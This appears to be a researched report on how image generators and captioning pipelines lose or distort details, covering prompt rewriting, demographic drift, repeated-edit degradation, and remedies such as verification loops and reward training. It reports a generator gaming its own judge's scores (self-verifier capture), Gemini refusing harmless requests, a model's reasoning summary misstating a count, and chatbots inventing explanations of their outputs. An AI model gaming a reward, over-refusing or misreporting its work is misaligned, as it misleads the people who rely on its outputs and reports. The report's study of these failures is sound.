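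According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, developers who used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's cloud service couldn't turn the rewriting off, though they received a copy of the new prompt. In Microsoft's example, the rewriting added a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier to the request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". These additions are fine for a poster, but a hotel that used the picture to show the view from its rooms might mislead guests about whether they could see the mountain.

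Automatic prompt rewriting could also make images worse for the user. The Decoder, a news site, reported that UC Berkeley researchers ran an experiment with 1,891 participants and found that rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage in image quality over the older DALL·E 2 by nearly 58%, compared with using the participants' own prompts. This figure doesn't measure whether the images were harmful.

Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026, but the practice has continued. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a system card from April 2026, describes a thinking mode that can search the web while it turns a basic prompt into a finished picture. Some details in the picture may therefore come from a web page the user has never seen.

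ChatGPT has also misrepresented its own users. For *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, Snyder collected pictures that ChatGPT had made of people doing their jobs. Four types of person accounted for 83% of the pictures, including a happy Black woman with a laptop and a rich white man in tech. About 20% of the people who shared pictures, or roughly 225, were Asian, but only about 15 pictures showed anyone East or South Asian. Many women got a picture of a man. ChatGPT probably worked from what users had typed in earlier chats, without a photograph, much as a generator works from a caption that doesn't mention sex or ethnicity.

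The collection was informal, and people may have been more likely to share pictures that got them wrong, but it would take a lot of selective sharing to turn 225 into 15. ChatGPT's own explanations, such as "I defaulted to creating a male representation", are much weaker evidence, because a chatbot can give a plausible reason without any record of how the picture was made.

### Gemini's historical pictures

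Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that in February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan confirmed that the feature used the Imagen 2 generator and that Google had tuned it to show a range of people. The tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

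Raghavan didn't say how the tuning worked. Many people inferred at the time that Gemini was secretly adding ethnic terms to users' prompts. That is plausible, since OpenAI had described doing something similar a few months earlier, but Google could also have produced the same pictures by retraining the generator.

Whatever the method, the case shows that correcting one default creates another, which can also be wrong. A varied group is a reasonable response to a request for football players, which was Raghavan's own example, but not to one for German soldiers in 1943. Captions make this problem harder, because a captioner may describe an old photograph as "soldiers standing in a row" and omit the clues to the place and year. A generator tuned for variety would then have no information showing that the scene was historical. The resulting image could mislead readers of a textbook, but might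 not matter to a designer collecting ideas for uniforms.

OpenAI's later figures suggest that an image generator can depict a varied range of people and still be historically accurate. On prompts such as "The founding fathers", where context settles what people should look like, DALL·E 3 matched the expected traits 92% of the time, and GPT-4o's newer built-in generator did so 97% of the time. On prompts for an individual that left race open, the share of white people fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with GPT-4o.

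### OpenAI gives the generator the photograph

That built-in generator, released on March 25, 2025, was part of GPT-4o itself and could use a photograph directly, without a caption in between. Its predecessor, DALL·E 3, was a separate diffusion model that depended on ChatGPT for its prompt. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar bildgenerering med 4o* (2025), the Swedish version of the launch announcement, says that users could transform their uploads or keep a video-game character consistent over several rounds of changes.

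OpenAI warned in its system card that this brought new risks and that, without safety controls, the model could alter photographs in ways "detrimental to the people depicted". At launch, OpenAI therefore refused to edit realistic photographs of children, which it identified with a classifier. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children and missed about 33. One in five of the pictures it flagged was not a realistic picture of a child. OpenAI had set it to treat borderline cases as children, so some young-looking adults would have been unable to edit their own portraits.

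OpenAI loosened its rules on depicting public figures with GPT-4o. It had tried to block all images of them in earlier DALL·E models, but GPT-4o could draw adult public figures unless they opted out. These images were subject to the same limits on sexual, violent and hateful content as edits of uploaded photographs. OpenAI argued that satire, history and education sometimes require showing a recognizable person.

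OpenAI's published tests don't show how much risk the photographs added. One test used only text prompts, based on real-world scenarios in different safety categories, and the full system broke OpenAI's rules in 6.8% of cases. Another used thousands of artificial conversations, some with uploaded images and some without, but OpenAI gave only the combined rate, which was 2.5%.

### Copying one photograph 74 times

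Two days after the launch, a user on X asked ChatGPT for an exact copy of a photograph of a friend. The copy looked "synthetic and a bit off", and the user thought it no longer quite looked like the friend. The user then repeated the request on each new picture, 74 times in all, and the last picture showed a dark-skinned, heavier woman resting her head on her hands, according to Know Your Meme's *Replicate This Image 100 Times* (2025).

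The Daily Dot's *People are feeding AI the same image 100 times* reports that a repost of the video reached 9.1 million views and that in other people's chains the subject's race often changed, usually from white to Black or Asian. It also lists sex among the traits that kept changing. This is doubtful for the original chain because The Daily Dot describes the first picture as showing a white woman, while Know Your Meme's wording could suggest a man.

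TechRadar's *ChatGPT viral trend gone wrong* reported that another chain turned a photograph of the actor Dwayne Johnson into brightly colored abstract art after 101 rounds. In a different popular chain, the white couple and passer-by in the "distracted boyfriend" meme became shorter and browner, but the prompt asked for the scene five seconds into the future, so the model was supposed to change the picture.

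These chains drift in the same way as caption-then-generate loops, but they were almost certainly built differently. OpenAI had just released a generator that took images as input, and the faces changed in small steps. Dogan and colleagues' results suggest that a caption-only loop would normally replace the friend with a stranger in the first round.

If each copy made from the picture itself keeps 97% of the original's influence, the change is barely noticeable after one round, but only about 10% remains after 74 rounds (0.97 to the power of 74). In a caption-only loop, the original's influence can fall below that level in two rounds. ChatGPT may also have written some text about the person for the generator, though users couldn't see whether it did. Words could therefore have contributed to the drift, but they weren't the only link between one image and the next.

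The direction of the drift is another reason to doubt that captions caused it. When prompts didn't specify a person's traits, OpenAI found that GPT-4o drew men 79% of the time, white people 67% of the time and light skin 59% of the time. Drift toward those defaults would more often have ended with a light-skinned man. Each copy may have slightly shifted the colors, and once the skin looked darker, later copies may have changed the hair and features to match. A Reddit user quoted by The Daily Dot similarly suggested a "cascade of small biases" in which each change sets off others. Nobody in these accounts tested either idea.

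The chains can't show how often such changes happen, because people had little reason to post a video in which the face stayed the same. In the comments on Language Log's *Replicate evolve the image…* (2025), one reader asked why anyone would use AI for a job that a photocopier does perfectly. The linguist Mark Liberman answered that repeated copying "reveals something about the programs' image-creation methods". The chains do show that the model redrew the whole picture each time, even when the user had asked it to change nothing. A dozen small edits to a portrait could therefore alter the face without the user ever asking for a different one.

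### Controlled tests of repeated editing

Professional users have noticed the same problem in a Google model. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* reports noisier pixels after the first edit, a slight color shift after the second, and smudging and lost detail from the third onward. It advises going back to the original image and rewriting the prompt instead of editing an already edited image. These findings are based on the experience of one photographer and a few other observers, and they concern image quality more than identity.

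*Banana100* (Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of the same model, supports this. The researchers started from 13 clean AI-generated pictures and ran each chain for 100 steps, producing 28,000 images in total. In most runs, they asked the model for an exact replica at each step. Serious problems, including visible noise and a failure to follow simple instructions, began after about 5 to 10 steps.

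Some errors changed the content. In a grid of nine cartoon portraits, the model reduced the characters' four eye colors to red and blue within five steps. In another run, the model was supposed to add one apple to a table at every step. It stayed at seven apples for three steps in a row, although its reasoning summary gave the count as eight, and then it added a whole row. An operator who relied on that summary to check the number of tablets in a picture would have approved the wrong number three times.

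Tang and colleagues tested 23 automatic quality scores that rate a picture without comparing it to an original, and 21 of them rated noisy images better than clean ones. One picture's score on the widely used BRISQUE scale, where lower is better, went from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies, although people could plainly see that the picture had become worse.

Tang and colleagues also tried a method popular with users, in which the model first reduces the picture to patches of color and outlines, then rebuilds a realistic image from them. The results were free of noise, but hardly any of the content survived repeated use. Captioning has much the same effect, because a caption keeps too little of the picture to preserve its noise. A loop that uses captions can therefore keep producing clean, attractive images with the wrong content.

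*Banana100* can't confirm the changes of race in the viral chains because Tang and colleagues left out realistic human faces, which they expected to become disturbing. The best controlled evidence on faces comes from *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), which tested three open editing models and found changes in the opposite direction. The models lightened people's skin in 62% to 71% of the edited portraits. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, compared with 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The edits changed the apparent race of 14% of the Indian people and 1% of the white people.

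The models lightened many white faces too, so part of the effect may be a general brightening of the image, but that can't explain the gap of about 30 points between groups. The study used different models and ordinary edits instead of exact copies, so it doesn't contradict the ChatGPT chains. Together, the two sets of results suggest that demographic drift in image-conditioned generation has no single direction, and that an operator would have to measure it for each model.

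### Restoring photographs that nobody attached

In 2026, users found that chatbots would "restore" a photograph that didn't exist. The prompt asked for the restoration of an attached photo, apologized for its "extremely strange" content, and demanded an image with no questions or explanation. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, tried it for the news site Android Authority in June, and the two products failed in opposite situations:

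| Input | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No attachment | Pointed out that the image was missing | Invented pictures |
| A blank white image | Invented pictures | Returned the white image |

ChatGPT did generate pictures for other users who attached nothing, so its behavior varied. Most of the invented images were weird or unpleasant. Gangwar did not publish one of Gemini's because it seemed to border on the illegal. This suggests that the output filter missed it, though nobody else can check. Neither company had explained the fault when the article appeared.

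The most likely explanation is that the request became ordinary text-to-image generation. The models had no photograph, so the user's remark that it was extremely strange was the only information about its content and served as the caption. The ban on questions may have made the models less likely to report that the photograph was missing. Repeating the prompt with a different remark, such as an apology for a boring photo, would be an easy way to test whether the remark served as the caption.

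This case may not have involved a captioner, but a caption-then-generate pipeline could have the same weakness when the input image is missing. If the upload fails and the captioner still produces a description, every later stage will work normally. Someone restoring a single picture of a grandmother would notice at once that the woman was a stranger, but an archive restoring 10,000 old portraits overnight might not, and could file an invented face under a real person's name.

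### Fidelity and likeness

Passing the photograph to the generator helps preserve details such as a warning label, but it also preserves people's faces. In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI warned that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people. If someone uploads a neighbor's photograph and asks for a picture of the neighbor being arrested, the result does more harm when the likeness is accurate.

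A caption usually removes the danger that the new image will show a recognizable private person. "A man in his forties with a gray beard" doesn't contain enough information to reproduce one particular man, so if the original picture shows him being arrested, the arrested man in the new picture will look like somebody else. The same loss of detail makes a regenerated missing-person poster useless, because it no longer shows the missing man's face.

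Captioning protects famous people less, because the generator may already be able to draw their faces. When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 3, ChatGPT replaced "Kim Jong-un" with "a political leader" and "Lebron James" with "a professional basketball player", but the generator sometimes drew public figures even when the prompt didn't name them. OpenAI then added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and an output filter. With these changes, 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures produced no pictures of them. Of 500 harder prompts from real use, 0.7% still produced such pictures, while ChatGPT refused 33.8% and later checks blocked another 29.0%. Leaving names out of the caption would therefore not be enough to keep a politician's face out of the new picture, especially if the caption mentions a distinctive haircut and the flag behind the podium.

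For image-conditioned editing, OpenAI hasn't published a separate failure rate for fake pictures of real people. Its tests of Images 2.5 put them in the same category as religious figures and attempts to get around the rules. In that category, 1.64% of the deliberately difficult prompts produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The rate for the previous version was 2.08%, and the difference could be due to chance.

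## Ways to reduce the failures and the evidence for them

If the "no swimming" sign in the lake photograph keeps disappearing from the generated image, either the captioner or the generator may be omitting it. These failures need different remedies, so an operator should find out which one occurred before trying to fix it. Reading the caption is usually enough to tell.

### Better captions

The easiest remedy is to give the captioner a better instruction. *MIRO* (2025), which describes a way of training generators, asked for captions "descriptive enough to allow a diffusion model to accurately reconstruct the image". More detail seems to produce closer pictures. *ScaleCap* (2025) compared its detailed captions of 50 images with captions by GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B. FLUX generated a picture from each caption, and 25 volunteers ranked the pictures by similarity to the original. The pictures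 from ScaleCap's captions ranked highest. But Yang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the gain comes from asking for a paragraph instead of a line.

Longer captions have drawbacks. Many older generators process at most 77 tokens, or roughly 60 words, so they may miss a sign mentioned in the last sentence. More detailed captions also contain more mistakes. *CCCaption* (2026) scores omissions and mistakes separately. Completeness is the share of the image's facts that the caption covers, and correctness is the share of the caption's claims that the image supports. If a photograph has 20 facts and a caption makes 16 claims, 15 of them true, completeness is 75% and correctness is about 94%.

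An operator who knows which details matter can ask the captioner for them by name, for example with "Copy any warning sign word for word." The list should be short, since Yang and colleagues' captioners did worse when they had a list to fill in. A direct request should preserve details that the captioner detects but would otherwise omit, though this is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured how many warnings it preserves. If the caption includes "no guard rail", the operator should change this to "an open edge" before passing it to the generator, because many generators draw an object even when the prompt says it is absent.

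### Training on the round trip

Developers can also train models to make round trips more faithful. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, built the training data for this without collecting human ratings. They started with about 7,600 photographs and had 11 captioners describe them. Stable Diffusion 3 drew a new picture from each caption, and a similarity model called DreamSim compared it with the original. For two captions y₁ and y₂ of a photograph x, the first one won if

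sim(x, G(y₁)) > sim(x, G(y₂))

where G(y) is the picture drawn from caption y. This produced 398,000 pairs of captions, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers also ran the process in reverse, from a prompt to a picture to a new description, which produced 468,000 pairs of pictures.

They then trained a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) for how well a text fits a picture. If y₁ is the winner, training reduces

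−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result gets smaller as the winner's score rises above the loser's. The finished model can score a caption without drawing anything, so it is much faster than a round trip.

On two test sets of detailed captions, the reward model trained on both kinds of pair agreed with human preferences 66.5% and 63.8% of the time. GPT-4o agreed 61.3% and 60.0% of the time, and comparing the redrawn pictures directly gave 58.6% and 61.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the improvement is real but modest. Bahng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning other models on their data improved results on a range of captioning and generation tasks.

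None of these figures measures whether a warning in the original image is kept in the new one, and overall similarity can easily stay high when the warning is lost. A similarity reward also doesn't increase when a caption states something the generator would have drawn anyway. *CycleCap* (2026) fine-tunes a captioner on this kind of reward. If the generator draws watches at 10:10 by default, such a captioner might learn to leave out the time when a watch shows 10:10, and the omission could go unnoticed until the operator switched generators.

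Question answering is a better basis for a safety reward. *CapRL++* (2026) trains an image generator by showing its picture to another model, which answers questions about the prompt using only that picture. The generator is rewarded when the answers are correct. This training improved how well two FLUX generators followed instructions. A developer could add questions about warnings, quantities and missing guard rails, and weight them more heavily.

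### Sending the original image as well

When details are hard to put into words, the operator can send the generator the original image along with the caption. In the clock study, a reference drawing raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 percentage points. But a photograph of a person also gives the generator that person's likeness. An operator who needs only the warning label could crop the photograph to the label and leave the face out.

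Even when generators are given the original image, they change things they should leave alone. *BluePixel* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image editors on 2,513 requests. An automatic judge counted an edit as successful only if it followed the instruction, preserved the rest of the picture and looked natural. GPT Image 2 did best, with a success rate of 74.8%. In one example, it was told to change a woman's expression, but it also closed the eyes of the man beside her and removed his smile.

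BluePixel's developers addressed this problem when they trained a faster version of their own editor. For each part of the picture, the training target was

target = M × edited version + (1 − M) × original

where M is 1 in places that the edit is meant to change and 0 elsewhere. The faster editor therefore learned to reproduce the original wherever nothing needed to change. For a single label in a fixed position, an operator can get a stronger guarantee by pasting the original pixels back into the finished picture.

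### Checking the new picture and trying again

*VisionDirector* (2025) describes a system in which a planning model splits a long instruction into separate goals and sends one or two at a time to an image model, unless it predicts that one attempt will meet them all. The image model makes several candidates, a judge picks the best, and a verifier marks each goal as met or unmet. If an edit makes the picture worse overall, the system returns to the previous best version.

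The developers tested it on prompts with about 18 goals each:

| Generator | All goals met, alone | All goals met, with VisionDirector | Text goals met, alone | Text goals met, with VisionDirector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 71.8% | 74.8% | 29.7% | 37.2% |
| Flux-Krea | 66.8% | 74.9% | 25.6% | 43.7% |
| Flux-Dev | 40.0% | 62.4% | 0.8% | 29.5% |

These figures are shares of individual goals. The weakest generator improved the most. More than half of the text goals still failed with every generator, which is a problem for warning labels. The planner and the benchmark's judge both came from the Qwen3-VL family, so they may share blind spots. The improvement on GenEval, from 0.87 for Qwen-Image to 0.94, is better evidence because GenEval relies on an object detector. The system is also slower because it needed 4.2 rounds on average, or 3.1 after extra training of the planner.

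The benchmark also counts a task as a success when the picture meets at least 80% of the task's goals, so a picture that met 17 of 18 goals and lost only the warning would pass.

BluePixel's loop is closer to what a caption-then-generate pipeline needs because its checker receives the original image, the new one and the instruction. The checker scores the result and describes what went wrong, so the system can revise the instruction and try again. After a limited number of attempts, the system returns the best of the candidates. Guan and colleagues show the loop's benefit with only three examples, including a café sign on which the plain editor wrote "COEFAE" and the loop produced "Decaf". The same scoring model also filtered the training data, guided the training and graded the main benchmark. Its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.76 to 0.84 on 150 image pairs, which is good but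 leaves room for shared errors.

Retrying helps much less when the caption is at fault. Suppose the caption mentions the lake's sign and the generator draws it 80% of the time. The checker approves 95% of the pictures with a sign and mistakenly approves 20% of those without one. If the system keeps redrawing until the checker approves, the share of accepted pictures without a sign is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%

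Now suppose the caption omits the sign, so that only 1% of the pictures have one. The share becomes

(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 95%

After a failed check, the system should correct the caption before it generates another image. A checker that compares the new image only with the caption would miss an error in the caption itself.

### When a model trains on its own verdicts

In a unified model, the same network can generate an image and score it. Scoring takes little compute because the model can score its internal version of the image before converting it into pixels. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) tested what happens when such a model trains on its own scores.

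The researchers used Scale-RAE, a model with about 3.9 billion parameters. It made 12 pictures for each prompt, and its language model acted as the judge. Each picture's score was how strongly the judge favored "yes" when asked whether the picture fit the prompt. Training then made high-scoring pictures more likely. The researchers trained the judge along with the rest of the model in one version and froze the judge in the other.

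In both versions, the model's scores for its own pictures rose while three outside scoring models rated the pictures lower. Chen and Pan call this self-verifier capture. The GenEval score, 49.5 out of 100 before training, fell by 9.4 points with the changing judge and by 7.6 with the frozen one. With the frozen judge, the generator learned to exploit errors in the judge's scoring. The changing judge also became less accurate. On 300 fixed pairs of good and bad pictures, its chance of scoring the good one higher fell from 81% to 63%. Freezing the judge prevents that decline, but the correlation between its scores and the outside models' scores still fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed.

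People noticed the damage too. Three raters, who didn't know which model had made which picture, compared pictures from before and after training for 100 prompts. When they had a preference, they judged the earlier picture more faithful to the prompt 67.9% of the time for training with the frozen judge and 74.1% for training with the changing one. They had no clear preference about visual quality, so the damage shows only when the pictures are compared with the prompt. The most common faults were wrong actions or poses, followed by wrong positions. In one example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer instead.

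Chen and Pan's main repairs are to lock the judge after 250 training steps and to use the outside models' scores in place of the judge's for about one picture in 16. The system chooses these pictures because the model's current judgment rates them much higher than the locked judge does. It also scores noisier versions of each picture, which makes the judge harder to fool.

| Scale-RAE | GenEval | DPG-Bench (detailed prompts) | Seconds per training step |
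|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.5 | 76.9 | – |
| Locked judge, no outside scores | 44.9 | 74.5 | 2.51 |
| Separate model judges every picture | 56.0 | 79.0 | 10.38 |
| Full repair | 60.2 | 81.3 | 2.91 |

The pattern was the same with Show-o2, another small unified model. In 61.1% of decided judgments, raters also preferred the repaired Scale-RAE to the version with a separate judge for every picture.

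A judge can be unsafe to train against even if it is independent. In a simpler version of the repair, the GenEval score was 54.4 when the outside models scored one picture in 16, but 51.5 when they scored every picture. The generator had probably started to exploit errors in their scoring as well. Developers therefore need to keep at least one judge out of training and use it only for the final test.

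A product can check its pictures without training on the results, so capture isn't inevitable. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that untrained unified models did better on questions about their own pictures. But a system that generates many candidates and keeps the ones its checker passes also selects for that checker's mistakes, though less strongly than training does. A checker from another supplier is less likely to share the generator's errors, but a second check adds little if it misses the same pictures as the first.

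### Human review

Chen and Pan also checked how reliable their human raters were by mixing in test items where one picture came from an unrelated prompt. The three raters they kept got 87 of 90 right, but they had already excluded a fourth, who scored below 80%. On the real comparisons, the raters agreed only moderately about faithfulness, scoring 0.44 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

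Reviewers should see the original beside the new picture and answer specific questions, such as "Is the sign still readable?" Adding a few pictures with known errors would show when reviewers stop paying attention. Checking 10,000 pictures at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. Human review is practical for a safety manual or a training dataset, but not for a consumer product that makes millions of pictures a day.

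### Proposals against demographic drift

Dogan and colleagues propose remedies for demographic drift at three points, but they did not test any of them:

- **Data:** balance each emotion and activity across demographic groups, and keep a small test set with hair, faces or backgrounds blurred to see whether the captioner's answers change.
- **Training:** teach the model not to use signs of age, sex or ethnicity when it recognizes an emotion or activity.
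- **Use:** name demographic groups in the prompt, monitor the drift, and regenerate a picture if heatmaps suggest that the captioner relied on something irrelevant, such as hair.

The training proposal could make failures worse in a caption-then-generate pipeline if it also removed age and sex from the captions. Naming traits in the prompt adds such details and is easy to try, although the generated images don't always match the prompt. Monitoring is the safest of these proposals because it doesn't itself change the captions or images, but someone has to decide how much drift is acceptable.

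### A checklist for one deployment

For example, a company might want to train a fall alarm for care homes without using residents' photographs directly. It has 10,000 photographs, each labeled "fall" or "no fall", and plans to replace them with generated pictures that keep the same labels. The new pictures are meant to lose the residents' likenesses, so the generator should not receive the originals. The captioner should state the person's posture, position in the room, approximate age, sex and skin tone, and any walking aids.

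| Detail | What has to hold | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Posture and position | Someone lying on the floor is still on the floor, in a similar posture | A model from another supplier answers the same questions about both pictures. People inspect every mismatch and 300 random matches |
| Age | Old people still look old | People label both pictures, because models often misjudge age |
| Sex and skin tone | They match for each person, and not only on average | A model labels both pictures, and people check a sample |
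| Walking frames, bed rails and helpers | They are present or absent as in the original | The other supplier's model answers fixed questions, with a "cannot tell" option |
| Additions | The new picture has no extra people or obstacles | A model lists what it detects, and people compare a sample of the pictures with the originals |
| Identity | Nobody can recognize the resident | Software searches the prompts for names, and staff who know the residents look at a sample |

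Posture comes first because an error in posture makes the label wrong. If the original image shows a person on the floor and the new one shows them in bed, the alarm learns that lying in bed is a fall. Even if reviewers find no such error among the 300 random matches, the true rate among matches could be as high as about 1%.

When a picture fails, the company should correct the prompt and generate the picture again instead of deleting it. If the generator tends to draw young adults, pictures meant to show old people would fail more often, and deleting them would skew the collection toward younger people even though every remaining picture had passed.

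The last test should use real recordings that were not used in training and were made with residents' consent. The company should count missed falls separately for each age group, since a good average could hide a poor result for people over 85. It should also train a second alarm on the original photographs with the faces blurred. If blurring protects residents' privacy well enough and the second alarm misses no more falls than the first, the company doesn't need the generated pictures.
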